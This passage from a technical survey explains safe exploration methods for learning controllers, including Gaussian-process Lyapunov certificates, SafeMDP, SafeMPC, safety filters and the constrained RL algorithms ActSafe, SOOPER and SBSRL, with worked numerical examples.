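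The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one, and the pendulum returned to upright much more effectively. The pendulum never fell during learning. Berkenkamp and colleagues knew the simulation's true dynamics, so they could check the certificate, and they found that the certified region lay inside the true region of attraction.

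The practical version lacks the exploration guarantee. It optimizes the policy by gradient descent, which may miss the best one, and it applies the GP's intervals directly instead of extending the safe set with Lipschitz constants. It also considers only exploratory actions close to the current policy's. Actions farther away are unlikely to enlarge the certified region, so the restriction uses data more efficiently.

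Berkenkamp and colleagues also fixed β at 2 in this experiment, as in the quadcopter flights, instead of using the wider proven intervals. They acknowledge that the decrease in v then holds with high probability at each state separately but not at all states jointly. V(c) is a region of attraction only if v falls at every state in it, so Theorem 3 does not cover this run. The run shows that the certificate was correct in one system with two state components, but it does not establish that the certificate would be wrong at most a fraction δ of the time.

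### The cost of the grid

As with SafeOpt's grid of candidates, each added dimension multiplies the number of points. If each state component ranges from −1 to 1 and τ stays at 0.02, the grid also has to become finer along each axis as dimensions are added, because distances in this theory add up across components.

| State components | Grid points | Time at a million checks per second |
|---|---|---|
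| 1 | 50 | under a millisecond |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 27 minutes |
| 6 | 730 trillion | 23 years |

Even a quadcopter that moves only in a vertical plane has a state with six components. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest an adaptive grid, with small cells only where the test is close to failing. They add that the check need not run in real time, because the system can safely use the last certified policy until the next calculation finishes.

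Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the state space into boxes and solve an optimization problem in each one for an upper bound on the change in v. If the bound is negative, v falls everywhere in the box, so they don't need the margin L_Δ τ. Their method assumes known dynamics, so a learner with a GP would also have to include the model's uncertainty in each box.

### Getting to the next measurement

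The algorithm picks the most uncertain state-action pair anywhere in the safe set and assumes that the system can get there. Berkenkamp and colleagues state this assumption and note that unreachable states limit any safe exploration method. For example, the certified region may include a state in which a pendulum leans slightly to the right and moves left at high speed. But to reach that state, the pendulum may have to start from a larger lean to the right, outside the region. The learner then cannot take a measurement there, even though the measurement would be safe.

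Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each trial can begin in any state. This assumption is realistic for a simulator or a small device that a person can place by hand, but not for an aircraft.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) bounds the total time spent exploring, including travel to the places where the learner takes measurements, and not just the number of measurements. The learner follows a policy that is safe for every dynamics model still consistent with the data, and takes a measurement when it reaches a place where the uncertainty exceeds a chosen tolerance. This requires planning several steps ahead.

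### Discounted value functions as Lyapunov functions

The pendulum experiment also needed a Lyapunov function, and Berkenkamp and colleagues used a value function from reinforcement learning. The value function J(x) of a policy is the total future cost from state x. Without discounting, J(x) equals the cost r of the current step plus J at the next state. If the cost is positive at every state other than the target, J decreases at each step until the system reaches the target, as a Lyapunov function must.

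However, the algorithm discounts future costs. With a discount factor ρ below 1, J(x) = r + ρ J(next state), and therefore

J(next state) = (J(x) − r) / ρ.

This is lower than J(x) only if r is greater than (1 − ρ) J(x). If ρ = 0.9 and J(x) = 10, a step with r = 2 lowers J to 8.9, but one with r = 0.5 raises it to 10.6. The argument for the undiscounted case therefore doesn't apply with discounting.

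*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) gives an example in which the optimal policy for a discounted cost can fail to stabilize the system. The next state is 2x + u, and each step costs x² + u². The optimal policy brings the system back to zero only if the discount factor ρ is above 1/3. For ρ = 1/4, the paper's formula gives a policy under which x grows by 22% and J by 49% at every step. This policy is still optimal because later costs have so little weight. As *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, small discount factors favor policies that account for only the next few steps.

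This does not make the algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues unsafe, because it treats the value function only as a candidate Lyapunov function and the grid test checks that v decreases, however v was chosen. If the candidate fails to decrease, the algorithm certifies only a small region or none.

Long and colleagues add a correction to the value function and relax the condition, so that v only has to decrease on a weighted average over several steps. In the example, the best earlier method with a correction could certify stability only for ρ above 0.81. Averaging over two steps lowers this limit to 0.62, still well above the true limit of 1/3.

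They also trained policies and Lyapunov functions together for systems with known dynamics. Averaging over three steps instead of checking one roughly doubled the certified region of a pendulum, from 42.9 to 89.6 in their units of volume. For a quadcopter in a vertical plane, the gain was only about 10%, and verification took longer. The relaxed condition lets the system leave the certified set for a few steps before returning. That is acceptable if the only aim is to reach the target, but a learner that relies on staying inside the set to avoid a wall needs the stricter one-step condition.

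### Learned Lyapunov functions

Even a valid Lyapunov function may have level sets that fit the true region of attraction poorly. If v is quadratic, its level sets are ellipses. When the true region is long and bent, the largest ellipse that fits inside it leaves out many safe states, and further measurements cannot add them.

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause therefore trained v as well in *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018). They defined v(x) as the squared length of a neural network's output, and built the network so that its output is zero only at the target. This makes v zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any setting of the network's weights, so they only had to check that v decreases along the system's trajectories.

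The method simulates the policy from states just outside the current certified level set. It labels a state safe if the simulation enters the level set within a fixed number of steps, since the policy can bring the system back from there. Training then changes v so that its level set includes the safe states and excludes the others, and the grid test certifies a new level set. Wrong labels don't invalidate the certificate, because the test doesn't use them.

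On a simulated pendulum, the trained function certified more of the true region of attraction than a quadratic function or a sixth-degree polynomial. The polynomial did poorly because the method that produced it could not account for the motor's torque limit. The certified region did not grow in every round and sometimes shrank when training disturbed the decrease of v near the target. Richards and colleagues ran this test with known dynamics. For safe learning, they suggest using the GP's mean prediction to reshape v while the safety test continues to use the confidence bounds.

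Many later methods train the policy and the Lyapunov function v together. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues with popularizing this approach. Chang and colleagues paired the training with a program that searches for counterexamples, which are states where the Lyapunov conditions fail. Zhou and colleagues extended the approach to unknown dynamics by training a neural network to model the system and using Lipschitz bounds to transfer the certificate from the model to the real system.

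Joint training often fails from a random initialization, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the policy to imitate a standard linear controller. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reduces the need for careful initialization. Its first stage produces a policy and a Lyapunov function that almost work, and its second stage removes the remaining counterexamples. These methods can produce large certified regions, but most assume known dynamics, which a safe learner doesn't have at the beginning.

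### A successor for industrial processes

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) combines a known linear model with a GP for the remaining error and uses a fixed quadratic Lyapunov function v. At each time step, the controller looks for the action closest to a standard linear controller's that still guarantees a decrease in v under the worst error within the GP's band. This requires solving only a small optimization problem at the current state, without first checking a grid. If no action guarantees the decrease, the optimization allows a violation of the condition at a high penalty, and the guarantee does not apply to that step.

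In simulations of a system with two state components, the certified set grew by 27.7% over 12 rounds, and no trajectory violated a constraint. In a second simulation, the controller had to keep the water in three connected tanks between 45% and 87% of their height. One level fell to 44.8% without the safety condition, but all levels stayed within the limits for about 2,000 seconds of simulated time when the condition was used.

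The absence of violations is weak evidence that the GP was well calibrated. In the first three rounds of the two-component test, no violation occurred even though the GP's 95% intervals contained only 37% of the true values. In a separate comparison of kernels on the same system, the squared exponential kernel's 95% intervals contained 34% of the true values, while those of a quadratic kernel, which matched the form of the true error exactly, contained all of them. Tonini and colleagues recommend checking coverage regularly and widening the intervals when it is too low. They also say that their one-step condition avoids the uncertainty that builds up over longer predictions but makes the certified set smaller than it needs to be.

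## Predicting several steps ahead and keeping a safe way back

A learner with a Lyapunov function needs to check only one step ahead, because every state in the certified level set has a safe next step. Without such a function, a system can move through a series of safe states and reach a safe state from which every continuation violates the constraint. Yang and colleagues use a test system that makes this easy to calculate. It behaves like a cart on a track, and its position must stay between −20 and 20. At each step the position changes by the velocity, and the controller can change the velocity by at most 2.

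If the cart is at position 11 with velocity 5, full braking takes it to 16, 19 and 20, and then it rolls back. If it starts at position 12 with the same velocity, full braking takes it to 17, 20 and 21, and 21 violates the constraint. The violation is already unavoidable at position 12, even though that position is well inside the limits and the next two also satisfy the constraint.

Yang and colleagues define a feasible zone as a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the constraint and every next state possible under the model also has an action in the set. A learner inside a feasible zone can therefore always continue safely. If it knows how the system moves but not where the hazards are, it can look for states it can safely reach and return from. If the movements are also uncertain, it can plan a whole trajectory that must end in a region already known to be safe.

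### States with a way back

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to a learner that has to travel between measurements. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, works on a finite set of states and knows where each action leads. It doesn't know the safety score of each state, which it models with a GP. It adds a state to the safe set only if the state passes three tests:

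- the predicted safety score is high enough, by the same kind of test as in SafeOpt;
- a single action leads there from a state already in the safe set;
- some sequence of actions leads back to the safe set, passing only through states whose scores are high enough.

Suppose a rover moves on six cells, with A, B and C in the upper row and D, E and F directly below them. It can move between neighboring cells in both directions, except between B and E, where it can drive down a ledge but not back up. The threshold is 0, and the safe set contains A and B. The GP gives the other cells these lower bounds:

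| Cell | Lower bound | Score high enough | One move from A or B | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −0.3 | no | yes | yes |
| D | −0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| E | 0.3 | yes | yes | no |
| F | 0.1 | yes | no | no |

A rover that checked only the next cell could drive from B down to E. It could then move safely between E and F, but every way out leads through C or D, neither of which is certified. One of them may well be safe, but the rover can no longer find out without taking a risk.

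SafeMDP keeps the rover in A and B and, like SafeOpt, sends it to the most uncertain expander. If another measurement at A raises the lower bound at D to 0.2, D passes all three tests. E passes too, because the rover can return from it through D. F joins the safe set a round later, when E is already in the set and F is one move away.

The theorem resembles SafeOpt's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never visits an unsafe state, and after enough measurements the safe set contains every state that a learner with measurement error ε could certify. The theorem limits the number of measurements needed but not the number of moves between them. The most uncertain expander may be far away, so the rover can spend much of its time driving.

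### The Mars terrain test

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 by 70 meter area of Mars, with a flat area, a hill and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The simulated rover moved one meter at a time in four directions. It would fail on a climb steeper than 30 degrees, so they set the threshold at 25 degrees, or 47 centimeters of climb per meter. The GP modeled the heights, and the learner derived the safety of each move from the predicted height difference. The same slope could therefore be safe to descend but unsafe to climb.

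They ran five strategies for 525 rounds or until the first unsafe move:

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | explored over 80% of the safely reachable area with no unsafe move |
| Without expanders | safe, but explored only a small part |
| Without the return test | soon had no safe route to its next target |
| Without the safety test | crossed the crater's edge and tried an unsafe move |
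| Random moves | tried an unsafe move |

The learner without the return test failed even though it checked the slope of every move, so slope checks alone were not enough on this terrain.

The run is weaker evidence for the safety guarantee. Turchetta and colleagues fixed the multiplier at √2, a value meant to keep each round safe rather than the whole run. Under the GP, a move that barely passes has about an 8% chance of being steeper than 25 degrees, though the gap between 25 and 30 degrees provides some extra protection. The team also had to tune the kernel to get both safety and useful exploration on a one-meter grid.

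### Cheaper estimates

The time needed to update a GP grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is a problem for a rover with a small computer. Murali and colleagues keep the return test but replace the GP with a weighted average of the measurements taken near each cell. Their program stores a few running sums per cell, and a new measurement changes only the sums of cells within a fixed distance, so the update time does not grow with the number of measurements. The method needs a Lipschitz constant L but no bound on the RKHS norm.

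The disadvantage is that more data can't remove all of the error. A measurement taken at distance λ from a cell may differ from the cell's own score by as much as Lλ, and averaging doesn't correct this. With their settings on a grid of 1,600 cells, the error bound is 0.35 after one nearby measurement, 0.15 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, but it never falls below 0.08. Their Mars test counted slopes above 29 degrees as unsafe, so with a margin of 0.08 the learner can't certify anything from an estimated slope steeper than about 25 degrees.

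On that terrain, the exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier GP method. The new method had no violations and the GP method had one, which is too small a difference to show which is safer. Murali and colleagues also used the same L as for their randomly generated grids, so the test doesn't establish that L was a valid limit for this terrain. Their method needs more measurements than the GP method, which is a disadvantage if each measurement requires a long drive.

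### Continuous motion

Cars and drones move through continuous states, and a fine grid over their positions, angles and speeds would be enormous. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) search for a route instead of computing the set of all states with a way back. The dynamics are known, and a GP models the unknown constraint. In each round, an optimizer looks for a trajectory of limited duration that starts in a known safe set, stays in certified states, passes a point where the GP's interval is at least ε wide, and returns to the safe set. The system follows the trajectory and measures the constraint at that point. Exploration ends when no such trajectory exists.

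The number of measurements n then satisfies

n / (β²γ) ≤ C / ε²,

with C depending on the noise as in SafeOpt's theorem. The bounds for SafeOpt and SafeMDP also contain the number of reachable candidates or states, which can be in the thousands. It drops out here because every measurement is taken where the interval is at least ε wide, and so adds at least ε² to a sum of squared widths that cannot exceed Cβ²γ. It makes no difference how often the safe set has grown in the meantime. The argument also doesn't require the most uncertain point, so the system can choose a sufficiently uncertain point nearby, or one on the way to a goal.

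Guaranteeing full exploration requires a further assumption about the dynamics. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can rotate only counterclockwise, with an obstacle at an unknown angle. Learning more about the obstacle would require moving the pendulum closer to it, and the pendulum could not then turn back. Their algorithm remains safe on such a system because it never moves the pendulum closer, but it leaves safe states unexplored. The assumption holds for systems that can steer locally in any direction, which they say generally include cars, wheeled robots and drones.

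### How a one-step error grows

When the dynamics are uncertain, the learner cannot simply calculate a return route, because an error in the first predicted state affects all later ones. Suppose the state is a single number and the next state is 1.2x + u, where u is the action, plus an unknown part that the model predicts to within 0.05. After one step the prediction is off by at most 0.05. The next step multiplies this error by 1.2 and can add another 0.05, which makes 0.11. If e is the one-step error and L the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, the error after k steps is at most

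e (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

For L above 1 this grows exponentially. But the calculation assumes the controller carries out its planned actions whatever happens. A real controller measures the state at every step and can correct deviations. If it subtracts 0.7 times the deviation from the planned action, the next deviation is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 times the old one, plus at most 0.05. L is now 0.5, and the error cannot exceed 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1.

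| Steps ahead | Error bound without feedback | Error bound with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 9.33 | 0.10 |

Suppose the plan has to end between −0.3 and 0.3, where a backup policy is known to work. Without feedback, a four-step plan must aim within 0.03 of the center, and no five-step plan can meet this requirement. With feedback, plans of either length can aim up to 0.2 from the center. The feedback corrections can change each action by up to 0.07 in this example, so the planned actions must stay at least that far from the actuator's limits.

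### Plans that end in a safe region

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) applies this principle in an algorithm called SafeMPC. Model predictive control means planning a sequence of actions, executing only the first, and planning again from the resulting state. SafeMPC uses a known model plus a GP for the remaining error, as in the 2017 pendulum work. It assumes a backup policy that keeps the system inside a given safe region once it is there.

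SafeMPC encloses the possible states at each future step in an ellipsoid. To get the next ellipsoid, it moves the current one according to a linear approximation of p, adds the GP's mean prediction at the center, and enlarges the result by

βσ + L_e l + ½ L_p l².

Here σ is the GP's standard deviation at the center, and l is the largest distance of any possible state and action from the center. The first term covers the GP's uncertainty. The second covers changes in the unknown error away from the center, where L_e is the error's Lipschitz constant. The third covers the curvature of p, where L_p limits how fast the slope of p changes. The planned actions include feedback, which keeps the ellipsoids small.

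A plan of T steps is acceptable if every ellipsoid satisfies the constraints, every possible action is within the actuator's limits and the last ellipsoid lies in the safe region. Suppose the learner finds a four-step plan. It executes the first action and looks for a new four-step plan. If it finds none, it executes the second action of the old plan, which still leads to the safe region. If it never finds another plan, the backup policy takes over after the fourth action, so the system remains safe.

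The theorem guarantees safety at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. All the ellipsoids rely on the same calibrated band, which holds for all states and times simultaneously, so a longer plan produces larger ellipsoids but does not increase the chance of failure.

Koller and colleagues tested horizons of one to five steps on a simulated pendulum, starting with 25 measurements from the safe region. In one experiment, they could place the pendulum in any state before each of 300 trials. In another, it ran for 200 steps without a reset. A horizon of four steps gave the most information in both experiments. With one step, the pendulum could only go to states from which it could return immediately. With five, the last ellipsoid was often too large at first to fit in the safe region. The learner also gained more information when it planned a second trajectory purely for exploration and required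 only that this trajectory and the return plan share the same first action.

The experiments by Koller and colleagues measured how much information was gained but didn't measure a failure rate. They used β = 2 instead of the multiplier the theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The safe region was also chosen to lie inside the backup policy's true region of attraction, which a learner on a real machine would not know exactly.

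### Errors that repeat

The ellipsoids are larger than they need to be because they are computed with the worst error at each step, regardless of the errors assumed at earlier steps, even though the true dynamics are one fixed function. Suppose the next state is −1.2x + u + c, where c is an unknown constant between −0.05 and 0.05. After two steps, the state differs from the prediction with c = 0 by −1.2c + c = −0.2c, which is at most 0.01 in size. The step-by-step bound is 0.11 because it allows c to change sign between the steps.

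Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, avoid this by drawing complete functions from the GP. The controller simulates its plan under each function and accepts the plan only if all the simulated trajectories are safe and end in a safe region. The method needs at least one function that is within ε of the truth everywhere. If p is the chance that a single draw is that close, it needs

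N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p)

draws. For δ = 0.01, that is about 5,300 draws if p is one in a thousand and 5.3 million if p is one in a million. The controller then adds a margin that grows by the formula for e above, but e now contains only ε and the limit on the noise. With ε = 0.01 and no noise, the five-step error in the earlier example falls from 0.37 to 0.07, even without feedback.

Tokmak and colleagues also drew random functions, but they had to assume that the true function came from the same distribution. Prajapat and colleagues assume only a bound on its RKHS norm. Their method needs many draws, and for the squared exponential kernel the number grows faster than any power of 1/ε. They illustrate the method on a simulated car with 200, 20,000 and 20 million functions.

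During operation, the 2025 controller discards functions that disagree too much with the observed motion. As a result, if an acceptable plan exists at the start, one provably exists at every later step, with probability at least 1 − δ. Koller and colleagues could not prove this and relied on the old plan and the backup policy instead. However, the 2025 controller learns its dynamics from data collected beforehand and does not collect data to improve the GP while it runs.

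### Safety filters

A safety filter applies the return test to actions that another policy proposes. That policy can come from any learning algorithm, including one that ignores safety. Before each action, the filter predicts where the action could lead and looks for a safe return from there. If it finds one, it allows the action and stores the return plan. If it doesn't, it substitutes an action that keeps a return possible, such as the next step in the stored plan.

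Suppose the cart from the beginning of this section is at position 5 with velocity 5, and the policy proposes to keep that speed. The cart would move to position 10, from where full braking would stop it at 19, so the filter doesn't intervene. At position 10, the policy again proposes to keep the speed. The cart would then reach position 15 with velocity 5, and even full braking would take it to 20 and then 23, past the limit. The filter therefore brakes at position 10, ten units before the limit but no earlier than necessary.

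An uncertain model makes the filter intervene sooner. If the velocity after the first action might be 6 instead of 5, full braking from position 10 could take the cart to 16, 20 and then 22. The filter would then have to override the policy at position 5.

Many filters don't use a learned model. Yang and colleagues note that most rely on hand-designed constraints, which are often so restrictive that the policy can do little. Other methods learn from recorded data when to switch to a recovery policy, but these depend on how well the data cover dangerous situations. A filter with a learned model can permit more as measurements reduce the uncertainty, as long as the learner can take measurements where it matters.

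### How far the zone can grow

A learner can measure only inside the feasible zone, so the zone and the model limit each other. Yang and colleagues studied how far both can improve. Their algorithm starts with a list of possible next states for every state-action pair. It computes the largest feasible zone under these lists, measures every pair inside it, and uses the results to shorten the lists for pairs outside it. It repeats these steps until it reaches an equilibrium, where the zone is the largest that the model allows and the model is the most accurate that data from the zone allow.

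The algorithm uses the Lipschitz constant L to shorten the lists. Suppose one pair leads to state 5, and a neighboring pair at distance 1 could lead to any whole number from 3 to 7. If L = 1.73, the neighbor's next state must lie within 1.73 of 5, so only 4, 5 and 6 remain. Removing every impossible state is computationally intractable in general, so the practical algorithm checks pairs against each other and may keep some impossible states.

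On the cart, the exact Lipschitz constant is 1.73. Yang and colleagues also tried larger values, as an engineer who doesn't know the exact one would have to:

| Lipschitz constant used | Rounds until equilibrium | Share of the true largest zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.8% |

An overestimate of 16% prevented almost all exploration. The abrupt change at L = 2 is probably partly due to the whole-number grid. In the example above, L = 1.90 still rules out 3 and 7, but L = 2 rules out nothing. On a simulated pendulum, which also used a grid, raising L from 3 to 4 reduced the share from 52% to 9%.

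The result also depended on what the learner knew at the start. The cart's learner found the whole zone when it knew the exact dynamics within two units of the target state, but less than half a percent of it when it knew them only within one unit. On a three-dimensional model of a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, the learner found 96% of the zone without any such knowledge. None of the simulations violated a constraint.

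Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high value of L and lowering it until exploration succeeds, but never below the true value. The learner gets no clear signal when L falls below the true value, because the zone also grows when L is slightly too low.

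## Neural network models and limits on expected cost

The carts and pendulums in the earlier experiments have only a few state components, but a learner that steers by camera images of 64 by 64 pixels receives 4,096 numbers at every step. GPs don't scale to tasks of this size, partly because their updates become too slow as data accumulate. Neural networks can learn from large inputs and millions of measurements, but a single network doesn't estimate how wrong its prediction could be.

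### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble, which is several networks trained to predict the same thing, usually from different random starting weights, provides this measure. Training makes the networks' predictions similar where data are plentiful, but they can differ elsewhere. The standard deviation of the predictions can therefore replace the GP's σ as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

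Suppose five networks predict how far the quadcopter will be from a wall one step later. In a familiar state they predict 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 meters. In an unfamiliar one they predict 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 meters. The mean is 0.80 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0.006 in the familiar state and 0.2 in the unfamiliar one. In a probabilistic ensemble, each network also predicts the size of the noise. Gusty wind then widens the range of distances each network predicts without moving the networks' mean predictions apart.

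For a GP, σ can be used to construct a band that provably contains the true function with a known probability. No comparable theorem covers an ensemble of five neural networks, whose members can all make the same mistake. The proofs therefore cover GPs or models already shown to be well calibrated, while the large experiments use ensembles, which have no such guarantee.

### A worst case that nobody can compute

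ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL are three algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), in which a policy's expected total cost must stay within a budget d. Let J(π, f) be the expected cost of policy π if f were the true dynamics. The data leave many plausible functions f, namely all those within βσ of the model's mean everywhere. The learner may try π only if

max J(π, f) ≤ d, where the maximum is over all plausible f.

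If the model is well calibrated, the true dynamics are among the plausible functions, so a policy that passes this test keeps its expected cost within d.

Computing the maximum is infeasible, however. Even if a plausible function could take only its lowest or highest allowed value at each of 100 places along a route, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions to simulate for a single policy, and the learner has to compare many policies. Each of the three algorithms replaces the maximum with something a computer can calculate.

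### ActSafe: explore first, collect reward later

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, extended SafeOpt's approach from a few controller settings to whole policies. In the idealized version, the learner starts with a set of policies known to be safe. A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

P(π′) is the worst-case cost of π′ over all plausible dynamics. D(π, π′) limits how much the expected cost can change when the learner follows π instead of π′, and it grows with the difference between the two policies' actions. With d = 10 and P(π′) = 6, a policy with D = 3 joins the set because the sum is 9, but a policy with D = 5 does not because the sum is 11. This test is SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule applied to policies instead of settings.

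ActSafe first explores for a fixed number of episodes, ignoring the task's reward. In each episode, it picks the safe policy that could encounter the most total uncertainty, assuming whichever plausible dynamics make that total largest. It is thus optimistic about how much it will learn and pessimistic about cost. It then optimizes the task's reward. The practical version is also optimistic about reward, but the theorem covers a final policy chosen for its worst-case reward.

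The theorem assumes that:

- the dynamics and the cost have known Lipschitz constants, and all policies are continuous;
- the noise is Gaussian;
- each component of the dynamics has an RKHS norm of at most B;
- the learner starts with at least one safe policy.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy tried then has an expected cost of at most d. After n* episodes, the final policy is also within ε of the best one that the learner could reach in H rounds of expansion. The number n* is the smallest that satisfies

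n* / (γβ⁴) ≥ C (H + 1) T⁶ / ε²,

where T is the number of steps in an episode and C collects the other constants. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies this bound by at least 64, so it shows that exploration ends but not when.

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with GPs on a simulated pendulum, with a limit on its swing speed, and on a cart with a pole, with a limit on the cart's position. ActSafe incurred no cost during exploration. A version that planned with only the mean prediction incurred costs, as did OPAX, an exploration algorithm without safety constraints. Both achieved a higher final reward than ActSafe. Even with GPs, the program only approximated the worst case, by simulating random trajectories for each plan and taking the highest cost among them.

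For larger tasks, they used an ensemble of neural networks and added the networks' disagreement, multiplied by a hand-tuned λ, to the cost of every step. In Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, the learner received only camera images, and its policy had 750,000 parameters. The cost limit was 25 per 1,000-step episode.

ActSafe had much lower costs than earlier algorithms for control from images, though one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. But the first 200,000 of the 5 million training steps were a warm-up in which violations didn't count. According to As and colleagues, a network with random initial weights cannot keep a learner safe. They compare the warm-up to data collection under supervision, which is realistic for some machines, but the warm-up means that learning is not safe from the first trial onward.

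ActSafe's results also depended on its numerical optimizer, which penalizes policies more heavily as they approach the limit. With a different standard optimizer and the same warm-up data, the learner did not stay within the budget throughout training. The low costs are therefore not due to the uncertainty estimates alone.

### SOOPER: a budget with a backup in reserve

ActSafe can perform badly for as long as it explores, because it ignores the task. SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, works on the task from the first episode. It needs a backup policy that is safe but may earn little reward, for example one trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER checks whether the budget would still be enough if the backup policy took over right after it.

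To answer this, SOOPER simulates the backup policy with the model's mean prediction and adds a penalty to the cost of each step:

c + λ‖σ‖,

where ‖σ‖ is the size of the model's uncertainty at that step. The total is an upper bound on the worst-case cost if λ is large enough. The reason is that the mean prediction and the true dynamics can place the next state only about βσ apart. Noise scatters the next state around both places. If the gap is small relative to the noise, the two clouds of possible next states almost coincide, and so do the expected costs from there on. The penalty covers the remaining difference at each step.

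The weight in the proof is

λ = C · ρ/(1 − ρ) · (1 + √q) β / σ_w,

where ρ is the discount factor for later costs, q the number of state components, σ_w the standard deviation of the noise, and C a constant at least as large as the highest cost of one step. For C = 1, ρ = 0.99, seven state components, β = 5 and σ_w = 0.1, λ is about 18,000. An uncertainty of just 0.001 would then add 18 to the cost of a step that can really cost at most 1. In a simulated cart-pole task, Wendl and colleagues varied the weight instead. Higher values kept the learner more reliably within its budget, and lower values gave more reward.

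SOOPER takes the proposed action if the cost so far plus the predicted cost is below the limit d. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. Suppose d = 10, the cost so far is 4, and the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the backup policy is 5, including the penalty. The total is 9, so SOOPER takes the action. It costs 2, bringing the cost so far to 6. The next proposed action has a predicted cost of 4.5, for a total of 10.5, so the backup policy takes over. The earlier prediction of 5 leaves about 3 for the backup policy, so the episode should end with a total cost of about 9.

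This resembles a safety filter, but a filter gives the learner no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. SOOPER trains its policy in simulated episodes that end whenever the switch would occur. The policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the backup policy would earn from that state, so it learns to avoid the switch whenever it can do better than the backup policy. In two simulated tasks, a version trained without these early endings still had high costs, while the full algorithm used the backup policy less and less often. A bonus for uncertain states encourages exploration.

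The safety theorem requires Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants, a bound on the RKHS norm, a well-calibrated model, and a backup policy that is safe under every dynamics function plausible at the start. If these conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected cost stays within the limit d in every episode.

Another theorem limits the total reward lost over N episodes, compared with the best safe policy, to the order of Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ is the maximum information gain from about N log N measurements. For the squared exponential kernel, Γ grows so slowly that the average loss per episode shrinks to zero. For other kernels, the theorem guarantees this only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N, which excludes the rougher Matérn kernels. ActSafe's theorem covers the reward after exploration but not the reward lost during it.

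Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER with ensembles on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid. They trained each starting policy under one set of dynamics and continued learning under another, for example with a longer pole or weaker motors. SOOPER was the only method that kept the average cost within budget in all five tasks. It also stayed within budget when random disturbances of up to a quarter of the largest possible action replaced the Gaussian noise assumed in the theory.

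In another test, on a navigation task, the backup policy also served as a guide. The target was half the size of the one the starting policy had learned to reach. A version with a hand-written braking rule as its backup stayed within the budget but learned more slowly. Versions that learned their main policy from scratch didn't succeed within 200 episodes.

### SBSRL: the same limit on every sampled model

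The penalty can be much larger than the true difference in cost, and its weight needs tuning. Vignola and colleagues avoid the penalty in SBSRL (Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning), which draws M complete dynamics functions and requires the expected cost to stay within the limit under each one.

Suppose d = 10, and a policy's expected costs under five sampled functions are 4, 6, 7, 8 and 12. The average is 7.4, so a learner that used only the average would try the policy. SBSRL rejects it because its expected cost under one function is above 10. If later data rule out that function, the policy may become acceptable.

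The proof uses the same idea as the sampling controller of Prajapat and colleagues: with enough draws, at least one sampled function is within ζ of the truth everywhere. SBSRL draws the functions once, before learning, and after each episode clips them to the GP's current band. If the band contains the truth, clipping can only bring a function closer to it. To cover the remaining gap, SBSRL lowers the budget from d to d − Δ, with

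Δ = ζ √q T² C / σ_w,

where C is now the highest possible cost of one step.

Both M and Δ show how cautious the theory is. For 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, two state components and σ_w = 0.1, keeping Δ at 1 requires ζ to be about 0.000007. The number of draws needed rises steeply with the number of state components, because a single draw has to be close in all of them. If the chance of a close draw is one in a thousand for each component, then for δ = 0.01 the learner needs about 4,600 draws for one component, 4.6 million for two and 4.6 trillion for four. Vignola and colleagues used 30 draws in their GP experiments and 5 with neural networks.

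The safety theorem assumes Gaussian noise and a starting model whose error has an RKHS norm of at most B. It also assumes that at least one policy stays within the budget d, with some slack, under every dynamics function plausible at the start. Under these assumptions, the true expected cost is at most d in every episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With further conditions on the smoothness of the model and the growth of the information gain, the algorithm also stops after finitely many episodes, and its final policy is within ε of the best policy connected to the starting ones by an unbroken path of safe policies.

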